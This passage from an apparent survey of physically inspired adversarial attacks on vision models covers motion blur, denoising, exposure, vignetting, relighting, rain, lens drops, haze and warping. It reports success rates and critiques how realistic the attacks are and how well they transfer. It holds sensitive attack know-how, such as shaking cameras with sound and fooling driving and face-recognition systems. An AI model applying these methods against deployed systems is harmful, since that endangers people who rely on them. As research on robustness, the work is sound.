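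Guo and colleagues limit how many weights in a kernel may differ from zero, and they require the pixel's own weight to stay the largest. Some more recent tests start from an image that is already blurred. Nan and colleagues start from a uniform kernel of 15 by 15 pixels and let each weight change by up to 0.025. Each weight starts at 1/225, or about 0.0044, so the attacker can raise a weight to more than six times its starting value. The uniform kernel heavily blurs the image before the attack begins, so some of the errors may come from ordinary blur.

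### Motion blur with tuned weights

Since separate kernels for every pixel give noise-like pictures, Guo and colleagues designed their main attack, ABBA (motion-based adversarial blur attack), to look like the blur of a moving object. A network called PoolNet first finds the most prominent object and separates it from the background. The attacker picks one shift for the object, θₒ, and another for the background, θ_b, and divides each into N equal steps. This gives N copies of the picture, and in copy i both parts have moved i steps. The attack then averages the copies:

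x′ₚ = Σᵢ kₚᵢ · [ (object shifted by i·θₒ/N) + ], evaluated at pixel p

All pixels of the object share one set of N weights, and all pixels of the background share another. The sum imitates a camera exposure, in which the sensor adds up the light from a moving scene while the shutter is open. An ordinary exposure gives every moment the same weight, 1/N. ABBA tunes the weights as well as the shifts, so its blur corresponds to an exposure in which the sensor collected more light at some moments than at others.

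The attack takes up to ten gradient steps and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues allowed up to 15 copies and shifts of up to 40% of the image's width and height. They used photographs from the NeurIPS 2017 attack-and-defence contest and made every adversarial image with the classifier Inception-v3. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, on Inception-v3 and three other networks, all four without any defence.

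| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 26.1 |
| ABBA | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| Separate kernel for every pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 71.2 |
| Noise, with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 97.8 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| Noise, with random resizing (DIM) | 98.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 |

MI-FGSM repeats FGSM over several steps, each of which keeps part of the direction of the previous ones. DIM also randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient, which helps the noise transfer to other models.

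On undefended networks, ABBA and MI-FGSM both keep about half their success when their images are tested on another network, and MI-FGSM starts from a much higher rate, so these figures do not show that realistic blur transfers better than noise. The per-pixel version transfers better than MI-FGSM but no better than DIM, and it loses the natural look that was the reason for using blur. ABBA's advantage over noise appeared only against adversarially trained networks.

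The Gaussian blur baseline is slightly harder to beat than it seems, because it must have involved some fitting to the source network. Gaussian-blurred images made with Inception-v3 fooled that network 34.7% of the time, but those made with Inception-v4 fooled it 14.2% of the time. A fixed blur would have had the same success rate in both cases.

Guo and colleagues also ran ABBA with the weights fixed at 1/N, so the attacker could tune only the shifts. Success on Inception-v3 fell from 65.3% to 36.4%, close to the Gaussian figure. Nearly half of ABBA's success on photographs therefore depends on an exposure that ordinary cameras do not make. Separating the object from the background matters much less, since moving the whole picture as one piece still gave 62.4%. Blurring only the object gave 21.0%, and blurring only the background gave 30.9%.

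Larger kernels and longer shifts raised the attack's success rate above 65.6%, to 94.8% on the source network and about 70% on the others, but the pictures looked worse. Guo and colleagues chose the middle settings as a compromise.

### Moving or shaking a real camera

An attacker who wants to produce the blur with a real camera cannot choose the weights, so Guo and colleagues fixed them at 1/N for this test. They also gave object and background the same shift, because moving a camera shifts both in the picture. They worked in AirSim, a simulator with realistic scenery, where they knew the distance to every object and could position the camera exactly. For each of 70 cars, they calculated an adversarial shift from a sharp picture, converted it into a straight-line camera movement and averaged the pictures the camera took along the way.

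| How they made the blur | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the sharp picture | 97.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Camera moved in the simulator | 85.3% | 9.7% | 14.6% | 11.0% |

The first column shows that evenly weighted motion blur can fool a network when its direction and distance are chosen using that network's gradient. The other columns show that this success barely carries over. Since both rows use equal weights, something else in the calculated images must have misled the other three networks, and real movement did not reproduce it. One possible cause is depth, because the calculation slides a flat picture sideways, whereas a moving camera makes nearby things shift further in the image than distant ones.

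Attacking a substitute network often works with noise, but it mostly failed in the simulator, even with perfect knowledge of the scene. An attacker would need the target's weights and fine control of its camera, and someone with that much access has easier options. Guo and colleagues suggest tampering with the camera's hardware or image-processing software. They also moved a real phone in the calculated direction while photographing a cup with a longer exposure, and Inception-v3 misclassified the photo. They determined how far to move it by trial and error, so the test shows that such a blur can occur, but not how often.

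An attacker can use sound to shake a camera without touching it. An earlier attack, Poltergeist, used sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) extends this to a webcam without dedicated stabilising hardware. Audible or nearly audible tones made the webcam vibrate and worsened the results of YOLOv11, an object detector. The attacker needed no access to the detector. The experiment used one camera model and one fixed loudspeaker.

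Vibration can also give real blur unequal weights. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), which attacks systems that follow many objects through a video, models the camera's displacement as a sine wave. A swinging sensor slows down before it turns, so it collects the most light near the two ends of its travel. If the exposure covers whole swings, the sensor spends about 29% of the time in the outermost tenth of its range, compared with 10% if it moved steadily. This produces a doubled edge instead of an even smear. The attacker tunes the vibration in simulation, within limits taken from the Poltergeist measurements, where the largest displacement was about 1 to 3% of the image width. The attacker has far less freedom than with ABBA's weights, but the uneven blur is physically possible.

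Heavy blur can do a lot of harm without any tuning. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) blurred the front-camera images of five systems that combine camera and radar. They call the blurs attacks, but set each strength in advance and used no information from the models. Vertical motion blur with a 20-pixel kernel cut the average precision of two object detectors by 20% and 14%. The mean error of one distance-estimating system rose from 2.0 to 7.2.

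Radar did not make up for the blurred camera image. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the design of the systems, which rely mainly on the dense camera image and heavily filter the sparse radar points. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered the second detector's precision by only about 3%. Increasing the blur kernel from 50 to 80 pixels did little further damage to either detector, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that moderate blur is enough to cause severe failure. The damage may also have levelled off because the other cameras' images stayed sharp.

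Blurring only the important parts of a scene may mislead a model less. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to mislead models that answer questions about six camera views of a road. The winning team blurred regions that a language model had picked as relevant to the questions. In the team's own tests, the blur barely changed the images by the contest's measure (a similarity of 0.998 out of 1), and the answers still scored 74.5 out of 100 for agreement with the answers on clean images. Drawing strings of meaningless characters across the views lowered the score to 64.7, and combining them with the blur lowered it to 54.4.

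### Blur that follows motion or depth

ABBA has to simulate movement because it starts from a single photograph. *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the real movement in a video to attack trackers, which follow one object from frame to frame. A tracker computes a map of scores over the image and places the object at the peak. The attack is designed to move that peak to the background position that already scores highest.

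The attack first estimates the optical flow between two neighbouring frames, which is how far and in which direction each pixel has moved. It uses the flow to construct 17 images that represent successive moments of one exposure, then averages them into a single blurred frame. The attacker tunes how the movement is spread over those moments and how much weight each moment gets in the average. Each of these two sets of numbers must sum to one at every pixel.

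The test on the tracker SiamRPN++ distinguishes the two. The tracker's precision, which measures how often the predicted centre of the object is close to the true one, was 87.8 on the original videos.

| Blur | Precision lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (steady movement, equal weights) | 1.6 |
| Only the movement tuned | 20.2 |
| Only the averaging weights tuned | 34.4 |
| Both tuned | 41.7 |

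Ordinary blur hardly affects the tracker, so almost all the damage comes from the optimisation. As with ABBA, the averaging weights matter most, but a real shutter does not vary them. Guo and colleagues note that tuning the weights adds visible artefacts.

Speed is a further obstacle in live video. The full optimisation took 662 milliseconds per frame, so the attack used it only on every fifth frame. A network trained to predict the settings in one pass took 43 milliseconds and still lowered the tracker's score by 32.5 points. SiamRPN++ needs only about 14 milliseconds per frame, so even the faster version slows the video noticeably.

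The attack's transfer is high only in comparison with noise, although Guo and colleagues describe it as high. Three trackers of other designs lost between 7 and 12 points to blur made against SiamRPN++. One of them, DiMP50, lost 6.6 and 10.7 points to the two blur attacks, and 3.4 and 2.0 points to two noise attacks. A version of SiamRPN++ built on a smaller network lost at most 2.5 points.

*Banshee* (2026) attacks trackers by using sound to disturb the gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a camera level, until the tracker switches to a different target. The movement is much larger than in typical blur, so digital stabilisation and learned denoising offer limited help. Limiting how fast the gimbal can turn reduced the attack's success.

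Defocus depends on distance instead of movement. For a lens with focal length f and aperture A, focused at distance P, a point at distance D spreads into a disc of radius

r = (A/2) · (f/D) · |D − P| / (P − f)

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, trained a network to add this kind of background blur to a sharp photograph, given a map of the distances in the scene. Their attack alters only the distance map. ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.3% of the sharp photographs, 86.4% of those with natural background blur and 4.6% of those with adversarial blur. The attack transferred poorly to three other classifiers, where the images made with ResNet-50 lowered accuracy by only 11 to 12 points more than natural blur did.

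A lens probably could not produce these images. The attack changed the map by at most 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the formula, for an object at twice the focal distance, a distance error of about that size changes a blur disc with a ten-pixel radius by less than a hundredth of a pixel. Such a small change cannot account for a fall from 86.4% to 4.6%. Most of the effect must come from how the rendering network reacts to small irregularities in its input, so the experiment gives little information about the risk from real defocus.

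### Denoising that changes the label

Phones routinely remove the random noise in photographs taken in poor light. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Pasadena*, asked whether denoising could also fool a classifier. In one example, Inception-v4 correctly labelled a grainy evening phone picture of a moped, and was slightly more confident after ordinary denoising. After Pasadena's denoising, the picture looked cleaner than the original, but the network labelled it "comic book".

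Pasadena gives each pixel two kernels. The denoising kernel d comes from a network trained to remove noise. The adversarial kernel a starts as a copy of d, and the attacker then tunes it. A weight map M, with values from 0 to 1, mixes them:

x′ₚ = Σ x_q · [ Mₚ · aₚq + (1 − Mₚ) · dₚq ]

If the denoising kernel would set a pixel to 100 and the adversarial kernel would set it to 130, an M of 0.2 at that pixel gives it a value of 106. Where M is close to zero, the software only removes noise.

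The map comes from an edge detector that finds outlines at several scales. Outlines cover a small part of most pictures but carry much of the information about what the object is, so the attack concentrates on them and denoises the flat areas as usual. The attacker tunes how much each scale contributes. The objective rewards a higher loss and penalises adversarial kernels that differ greatly from the denoising ones. It also limits the kernel's size but, unlike ABBA's objective, does not require the weights to sum to one. A pixel can therefore become brighter or darker than everything around it, which gives the attacker some of the freedom of additive noise.

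In the main test, Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 25 grey levels to the NeurIPS photographs. Pasadena fooled each of the three source networks on 100% of the images. The images it made with Inception-v3 as the source also fooled Inception-v4 (75.8%), Inception-ResNet-v2 (72.7%) and ResNet-50 (78.2%), compared with 48.3%, 49.2% and 52.3% for DIM. The ResNet-50 figure probably overstates the transfer. The weakest attack in the comparison scored 25 to 26% on that network whichever source it used, which suggests that ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the noisy images even without an attack.

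Pasadena's high transfer rates and its cleanest pictures also come from different settings. Cheng and colleagues measured transfer with the attack spread over a large area, where the SSIM against the clean photograph was only about 0.4. The noisy photographs scored at least as well after other attacks had added up to 8 more levels of noise. With milder settings, Pasadena still fooled the source network every time at an SSIM of about 0.6.

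A second test measures both image quality and attack success on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of small pictures with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. The figures below are for shot noise, the graininess caused by light arriving in separate particles, and for images made with ResNet-101.

| Noise severity | SSIM before | SSIM after | Success on ResNet-101 | Success on EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
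| 1 | 0.828 | 0.844 | 82.3% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 0.639 | 0.714 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.540 | 47.6% | 23.7% |

The images got cleaner, and the label still changed in about half to four-fifths of cases. The gain is small at low severity, where there is little noise to remove. For speckle noise at severity 1, the SSIM fell slightly, from 0.869 to 0.865. Transfer is far weaker than on the NeurIPS photographs.

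A cleaner image is not necessarily safer to classify, although random noise does lower accuracy and removing it usually helps. A quality score adds up errors over the whole picture, whatever their direction, while the loss depends on whether the errors line up with the gradient. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 25.5 levels, which gives a PSNR of 20 dB, and a denoiser reduces the remaining error to 8 levels, or 30.1 dB. If an attacker then moves a tenth of the pixels by 20 levels each, the total error rises to about 10.2 levels and the PSNR drops to 28.0 dB, which is still 8 dB better than the original noisy image. The attacker added less error than the denoiser removed, but all of the added error pushes towards the wrong label, whereas the effects of the random error largely cancelled out in the network.

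This reasoning does not depend on a special denoiser. When Cheng and colleagues replaced both of Pasadena's neural networks with a plain Gaussian filter and a classical edge detector, the attack still fooled Inception-v3 on 99.9% of the images. They also tried ordinary denoising followed by a separate noise attack. One such attack, Carlini and Wagner's C&W, searches for the least noise that will change the label. It fooled Inception-v3 on every denoised image and produced better image quality than Pasadena did. It was weaker than Pasadena only in transfer, fooling the other three networks on 46 to 49% of the images.

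## Attacks that imitate exposure changes and rain

Blurring and denoising mix each pixel with its neighbours. Changing the exposure multiplies each pixel by a brightness factor, and imitating rain adds bright streaks to the picture. A viewer may attribute either change to poor light or bad weather. In most published experiments, though, attacks work much less well when researchers restrict them to changes that a real camera, lamp or fog could easily produce.

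### A brightness factor for every pixel

In the scaling attack, x′ = x ⊙ E, the attacker adjusts an exposure map E that has one factor per pixel. Pixel values are never negative, so raising a factor never darkens its pixel. The best direction to change each factor is therefore the direction in which FGSM would change its pixel.

The three pixels in the FGSM example have values of 120, 45 and 200 and gradient entries of 0.020, −0.005 and 0.001 per level. If each exposure factor can move by up to 0.04 from 1, the attacker picks factors of 1.04, 0.96 and 1.04, which give values of 124.8, 43.2 and 208. The loss rises by about 0.11, compared with 0.095 when all three pixels brighten by 4%, because the attacker darkens the second pixel instead of brightening it. In a photograph the gradient changes sign in thousands of places, so a free exposure map looks like FGSM noise that is stronger in bright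 areas and weaker in dark ones.

A longer exposure brightens the whole picture, while uneven lighting changes its brightness gradually from one area to another. Uneven lighting is common in photographs of the retina because the light has to enter and leave through the pupil and reflects around the inside of the eye. Cheng and colleagues wanted their retinal attack to imitate such faults, so they needed to make the exposure vary smoothly across the image.

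### Fusing copies at several exposures

Their method borrows from bracketing, in which a photographer takes the same picture at several exposures and then combines them. It has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the photograph, xᵢ = x · 2^eᵢ. A setting of e = 1 doubles the brightness, and e = −1 halves it.
2. Split each copy into a Laplacian pyramid. The software repeatedly blurs and shrinks the picture and stores the detail that each round removes. The fine levels hold edges and texture, and the last level holds a small, blurred version of the whole picture.
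3. At each level, average the copies using weight maps Wᵢ that sum to one at every point.
4. Rebuild a full picture from the averaged levels, adjust the weights in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat.

The copies are all multiples of one photograph. Apart from rounding and clipping, the method therefore gives each pyramid level l an exposure map of its own:

level l of x′ = (Σᵢ Wᵢ · 2^eᵢ) ⊙ (level l of x)

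If the copies have half, normal and double brightness, and their weights at a given point are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the factor there is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.2.

The weights can still vary freely from point to point, but the pyramid limits how much they damage the picture's appearance. In an evenly coloured area, the values at a fine level are close to zero, so multiplying them creates no speckle. At a coarse level, each value spreads over several pixels when the software rebuilds the picture, so the brightness changes gradually.

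Smooth exposure maps made to fool one network rarely fooled another, so Cheng and colleagues also built a convolutional version. It replaces each weight with a small kernel, for example 3 by 3 values, so each pixel also draws on its neighbours in every copy. This combines an exposure change with a separate blur for every pixel. In the motion-blur experiments, that kind of blur also transferred better than realistic blur.

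### The test on retinal photographs

Cheng and colleagues tested both versions on EyePACS, a large public collection of retinal photographs graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They trained three networks to assign the grades and attacked each one. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of images made with ResNet50.

| Attack | ResNet50 (source) | MobileNet | EfficientNet |
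|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 100 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| Repeated FGSM, designed to tolerate small shifts | 100 | 62.9 | 18.9 |
| Exposure, single weights | 98.6 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Exposure, 3×3 kernels | 99.6 | 84.6 | 81.8 |

Using each of the three networks as the source gives six transfer tests. The kernel version did best in four of them. Repeated FGSM did better in the two against ResNet50, with 47% and 55% compared with the kernel version's 37% and 25%.

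The kernel version is the exposure attack whose SSIM reached only about 0.7 at best, while the single-weight version never averaged below 0.97. Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of pyramid levels and the kernel size. Averaging their six transfer tests gives these success rates:

| Pyramid levels | Single weights | 3×3 kernels | 5×5 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pyramid) | 58% | 43% | 44% |
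| 3 | 9% | 60% | 35% |

With single weights and no pyramid, the attack is essentially the free exposure map, and it transfers about as well as the best kernel version. Adding the pyramid makes the exposure believable but cuts transfer from 58% to 9%, so what transferred to other networks must have been mostly the part of the map that looks like noise. Kernels restore transfer in only one tested combination, the one Cheng and colleagues used in their main comparison.

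The kernel version also tends to overexpose the picture, and the experiment did not compare it with ordinary overexposure of the same strength. Some of the 80% success on other networks may therefore come from the heavy loss of contrast rather than the tuning.

### Vignetting, relighting and colour shifts

Nearly all lenses darken a picture towards its corners, an effect called vignetting. *AVA* (Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2021) imitates this by multiplying the picture by a map built from a physical model. One part of the map is 1/(1 + (R/f)²)², where R is the distance from the centre and f is the focal length, so a pixel at half the focal length from the centre keeps 64% of its brightness. Tuning the model's four physical parameters fooled four networks on only 9 to 21% of the NeurIPS 2017 photographs. Letting part of the map vary from pixel to pixel, mainly towards the edges, raised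 the success rate to between 97 and 99%. This version fooled other networks on 16 to 29% of images.

Relighting changes how light falls on a face. In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (2021), Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe the lighting with nine numbers and multiply each pixel by the ratio of the new shading to the old. They attack FaceNet, which scores how similar two photographs are. On unaltered photographs, a pair showing the same person scored higher than a pair showing different people 99.7% of the time. This fell to 95% under random lighting changes and to 72% under adversarial ones of the same maximum size.

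The relit faces also lowered the figure for two other recognition systems, from 95% and 96% to 73% for both. This is unusually good transfer for a smooth change with nine settings. Harsh light accounts for part of the drop, since random lighting lowered the figure to 88% for both systems.

Zhang and colleagues then used a robotic arm to move a lamp until the light on one volunteer's face matched the calculated lighting. This lowered the face's similarity to a reference photograph from 0.71 to 0.59, about 30% of the drop caused by the digital attack, which had lowered it to 0.31. Whether a system would reject a match at 0.59 depends on its threshold.

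Colour attacks change hue more than brightness. The first, *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, and leaves brightness unchanged. Later attacks treat regions separately. *ColorFool* (2019) preserves the colours of regions where people quickly notice a change, such as those showing a person, and recolours the rest. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) also uses a substitute network's gradient to refine the colours.

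Fazlija and colleagues' study of human ratings included both the uniform shift and Natural Color Fool, which people rated worst of all the attacks. The uniform shift fooled the target network on 14% of images, far less often than Natural Color Fool, but its average rating was better, at −1.06. Choosing colours region by region, as Natural Color Fool does, made the attack more effective without making the pictures more believable. Natural Color Fool still ranked first when eight automatic measures were combined into a single ranking.

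### Rain streaks from moving dots

Raindrops fall fast enough to smear into streaks while a camera's shutter is open. Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, imitate this in four steps:

1. Fill an image with random bright values and set all but 0.5% of them to zero. In a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, about 447 bright dots remain.
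2. Shift the dots along one direction in small, equal steps, and keep a copy after each step.
3. Add up the copies, using tunable weights, so that each dot becomes a streak.
4. Add the layer of streaks, R, to the photograph: x′ = x + R.

This rain attack sums shifted copies, as the motion-blur attack ABBA did, but it moves only the dots rather than the object and background. The attacker tunes the dots, which control how heavy the rain is; the shift, which sets the direction and length of the streaks; and the weights, which set their brightness and smoothness. Each has a limit intended to keep the rain realistic. After 20 gradient steps, the attacker keeps the picture that produced the highest loss.

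Zhai and colleagues used the NeurIPS 2017 photographs and the same four networks as in the ABBA tests. They also tested ordinary rain streaks that covered the same area of the picture. Success rates are in per cent.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rain | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial rain | 98.6 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
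| Noise (MI-FGSM) | 97.8 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 47.7 |

The networks misclassified at most about 4% of the clean photographs, so ordinary rain does considerable harm by itself. Tuning the rain adds 53 points on the source network but only 9 to 19 on the others, so most of the adversarial rain's apparent transfer would have occurred with untuned rain. The two kinds of rain were matched only in area, and a difference in brightness could explain some of the remaining gap.

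The attack does not depend heavily on the streak shape. When Zhai and colleagues limited the shift to a twentieth of its usual value, so the dots hardly smeared, the attack still fooled the source network on 85% of images.

Adversarial rain fooled three networks adversarially trained on noise in 59 to 68% of images, compared with 7 to 16% for the noise attack MI-FGSM. This suggests that defences against noise offer little protection from adversarial rain. Zhai and colleagues do not give a figure for ordinary rain on these networks, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from tuning the rain to fool them.

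They also attacked Faster R-CNN, an object detector, and measured its mean average precision, a score for how accurately it identifies objects and places boxes around them. Rain lowered the score from 43.8% to 2.2% on COCO, a set of everyday scenes, and from 74.6% to 5.6% on KITTI, a set of road scenes. The strongest noise attacks lowered the scores almost as much on the detector they were made for, to 3.3% and 8.7%. When rain made for this detector was applied to four versions with different image-processing networks, they scored between 8% and 28%. These tests again lack a comparison with ordinary rain.

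### Why added rain differs from bounded noise

Rain attacks are additive, since they add a rain layer R to the image x to produce x′ = x + R. The layer is a difference image δ like any other, and an attacker could add the same layer to another photograph. It differs from classic adversarial noise in its size, its structure and how it avoids suspicion.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a dot with a value of 1.0 and a weight of 0.3, the usual maximum, adds 0.3 to a pixel. That is about 76 grey levels, more than nine times the common L-infinity limit of 8. But 447 streaks of 20 pixels each would cover at most a tenth of the picture, whereas FGSM alters nearly every pixel value.

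Rain also gives the attacker less choice at each pixel. Streaks run in one direction and can only brighten what is behind them, so the attacker could not darken the second pixel in the three-pixel example. Zhai and colleagues use an L0 limit, but it applies to the dots before they are smeared into streaks, so it controls how dense the rain is without bounding the change to the finished picture.

Adversarial noise is usually meant to be invisible, but Zhai and colleagues deliberately made the rain visible. It is stealthy only in that viewers see rain and don't suspect an attack. The scene must be one where rain is plausible, because streaks of rain across a photograph of a kitchen would attract attention.

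### Drops on the lens

A drop on a lens or windscreen, unlike one falling through the scene, blurs the part of the picture behind it and bends the light, which moves pixels. Lens drops therefore belong with filtering and warping. A lens drop in front of an even grey sky changes almost nothing, whereas a rain streak would show up clearly there.

*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) simulates each raindrop by combining a circle and an oval, then applying Gaussian blur and a fish-eye distortion inside the shape. The attacker tries random positions within the regions that matter most to the network's decision, keeps those that lower accuracy the most, and uses the same pattern for all pictures of a class. On ImageNet pictures that VGG-19 had classified correctly, accuracy fell to 72% with 10 drops and 39% with 40.

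In one example, randomly placed drops lowered accuracy by 3 points, carefully chosen positions lowered it by 60, and a third arrangement by 23. Three arrangements are too few to estimate the average effect of random drops, but they show how much position can matter. Guesmi and colleagues propose printing the pattern on a translucent sticker for the lens, but these results come from simulation.

In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a generative adversarial network to produce raindrops, using 1,119 pairs of photographs with and without drops. In such a network, one part produces pictures and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. An attacker then tunes the 64 numbers that control the generated drops. The attack fooled the six target networks on 84 to 91% of images.

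When the attacker had no access to the target network's internals, the raindrops succeeded on 48 to 63% of images and beat noise in nearly every test. But the raindrops had an advantage in this comparison, because the attacker tried several random patterns on the target and kept one that worked, whereas the noise was generated using another network without such trials.

### Haze as a mixture with airlight

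Haze dims the light coming from an object and adds light that the air scatters towards the camera. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, use the standard model of this process:

x′ = x · t + A · (1 − t), where t = exp(−β · d)

Here t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, d is the distance to the object, β is the density of the haze and A is the brightness of the atmospheric light. *DRACO-DehazeNet* (2024), a paper on removing haze, calls the first term direct attenuation and the second airlight.

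With A at 230 grey levels and t at 0.6, a pixel of 45 becomes 119 and a pixel of 200 becomes 212, so their difference shrinks from 155 levels to 93. A pixel of value x changes by (1 − t)(A − x), so haze moves every pixel towards the same pale grey and affects dark, distant objects most. Unlike the rain layer, the change haze makes depends on the original image.

Gao and colleagues estimate the distances with a separate network and tune A and β. Letting both vary freely from pixel to pixel produced noisy pictures, as it did with exposure. They then tried two restrictions. Uniform haze, with one value each of A and β for the whole picture, fooled four networks on only 3 to 17% of images, while letting A and β vary smoothly across the picture fooled them on 96 to 100%.

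The starting picture already contains haze, so the low success of the uniform version suggests that ordinary haze of this density does little harm to these networks. Nearly all the damage comes from choosing where the haze is thicker. Within one picture, β can range from zero to twice its starting value. Real haze can be patchy too, but an attacker would have to control the shape of each patch.

On the NeurIPS photographs, smooth haze transferred reasonably well despite its restrictions. It fooled other networks in 29 to 61% of cases and beat MI-FGSM in seven of twelve tests. Smoothness alone therefore does not prevent transfer, although it nearly eliminated transfer in the retinal experiment.

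### Synthetic weather and physical tests

Liu and colleagues say that adversarial rain and haze often look unnatural, either because the weather models are too simple or because the designers prioritized a strong attack over realism. Guesmi and colleagues criticize FakeWeather, an earlier attack that covers pictures with masks imitating rain, snow or hail. They call its patterns unrealistic and pixelated.

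Research on removing haze had the same difficulty. Test collections before *O-HAZE* (2018) used synthetic haze and a simplified optical model. *O-HAZE* contains photographs of 45 outdoor scenes with and without real haze, which was produced by a haze machine.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model the scene's lighting or how drops reflect and refract light. They asked 30 students to rate 60 rainy pictures for realism. The adversarial rain scored about as well as rain from a physics-based renderer and better than rain from four datasets used to train rain-removal software. All the pictures contained synthetic rain, so the ratings do not show whether anyone would mistake the adversarial rain for real rain.

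To test the attack physically, the researchers poured water from a watering can and used an electric fan to set its direction. Faster R-CNN made errors on the photograph, as it had on the digital version. However, the two pictures did not look very similar, and the brightness weights could not be controlled in falling water. The test also had no comparison with water poured at random, so it is unclear whether the calculated settings caused the errors.

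Liu and colleagues ran a larger physical test with real drops. They sprayed water on a pane of glass, held it between a camera and a screen showing one picture, and moved the glass for five seconds. They counted the attack as a success if any frame of the video fooled the network. It succeeded on 92% of the NeurIPS photographs, 54% of a set of Chinese road signs and 59% of a set of German ones.

These figures do not give the chance that a wet lens will mislead a classifier at a particular moment. If each of the 150 frames in a five-second video at 30 frames per second had an independent 0.5% chance of causing an error, about 53% of videos would contain at least one error and count as successes. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the true rate per frame could be much higher, but the published figures are not enough to determine it. The 92% may also include photographs that the network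 misclassifies without any water, since its accuracy on clean photographs was only 76%.

The generated drops resemble real ones enough that training on them partly protects the networks against real drops. After Liu and colleagues trained the networks on generated drops, the success rate of real drops in the same test fell from 92% to 69% on the photographs, from 54% to 27% on the Chinese signs and from 59% to 37% on the German signs.

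## Attacks that move pixels: warping and face morphing

An attacker can use software to shift parts of an image slightly, as a raindrop on a lens does, and can choose where every pixel goes. If neighbouring pixels move together, viewers often miss the change even when it is many times larger than the usual norm bounds allow.

### Reading pixels from shifted positions

A displacement field stores two numbers for each pixel of the altered picture. They give the distance to the right, Δu, and the distance down, Δv, at which the software looks in the original for that pixel's value. The position usually falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, write this as

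x′ₚ = Σ x_q · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

where (u, v) is the position to read for pixel p, and the sum runs over the four surrounding pixels q. Suppose the attacker makes the top-left pixel of a block of four read its value from 0.2 pixels further right and 0.1 further down:

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 50 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 36.0 |
| Top right | 200 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 36.0 |
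| Bottom left | 60 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 4.8 |
| Bottom right | 220 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 4.4 |

The new value is 81.2. A displacement of less than a quarter of a pixel has raised the value by 31 levels, almost four times the common L-infinity limit of 8. As with blur, the new value stays between the values of the darkest and brightest of the four pixels.

To decide where to move a pixel, the attacker multiplies its gradient entry by the brightness difference in each direction. If the loss rises by 0.020 per brightness level at the top-left pixel, reading further right raises the loss at a rate of 0.020 × 150, or 3.0 per pixel of displacement, while reading further down raises it at a rate of only 0.020 × 10, or 0.2. In an evenly coloured area both rates are zero. This fits the results of Xiao and colleagues, in which displacements were usually largest near the edges of objects.

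### Spatially transformed adversarial examples

Their attack looks for the field that minimises L_adv + τ · L_flow. The first term is the amount by which the best other label outscores the attacker's chosen wrong label, and it falls to zero once the chosen label leads. The second is a smoothness penalty, summed over every pixel p and its neighbours q:

L_flow = Σ √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

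If one pixel moves by (0.2, 0.1) and its neighbour stays still, the pair adds about 0.22 to the penalty. If both move by the same amount, they add nothing, so shifting the whole picture sideways adds no penalty. The penalty therefore discourages tears and ripples without limiting how far the picture moves. The two terms are balanced by τ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.05 in their main tests.

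The attack made undefended networks output the chosen label for at least 98.8% of images, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues then tested defended networks, and the table gives success rates, in per cent, against those adversarially trained with PGD.

| Network | FGSM | C&W | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 4.4 | 3.0 | 48.4 |
| Digits, model B | 9.0 | 3.0 | 49.8 |
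| Digits, model C | 2.1 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 31.6 |

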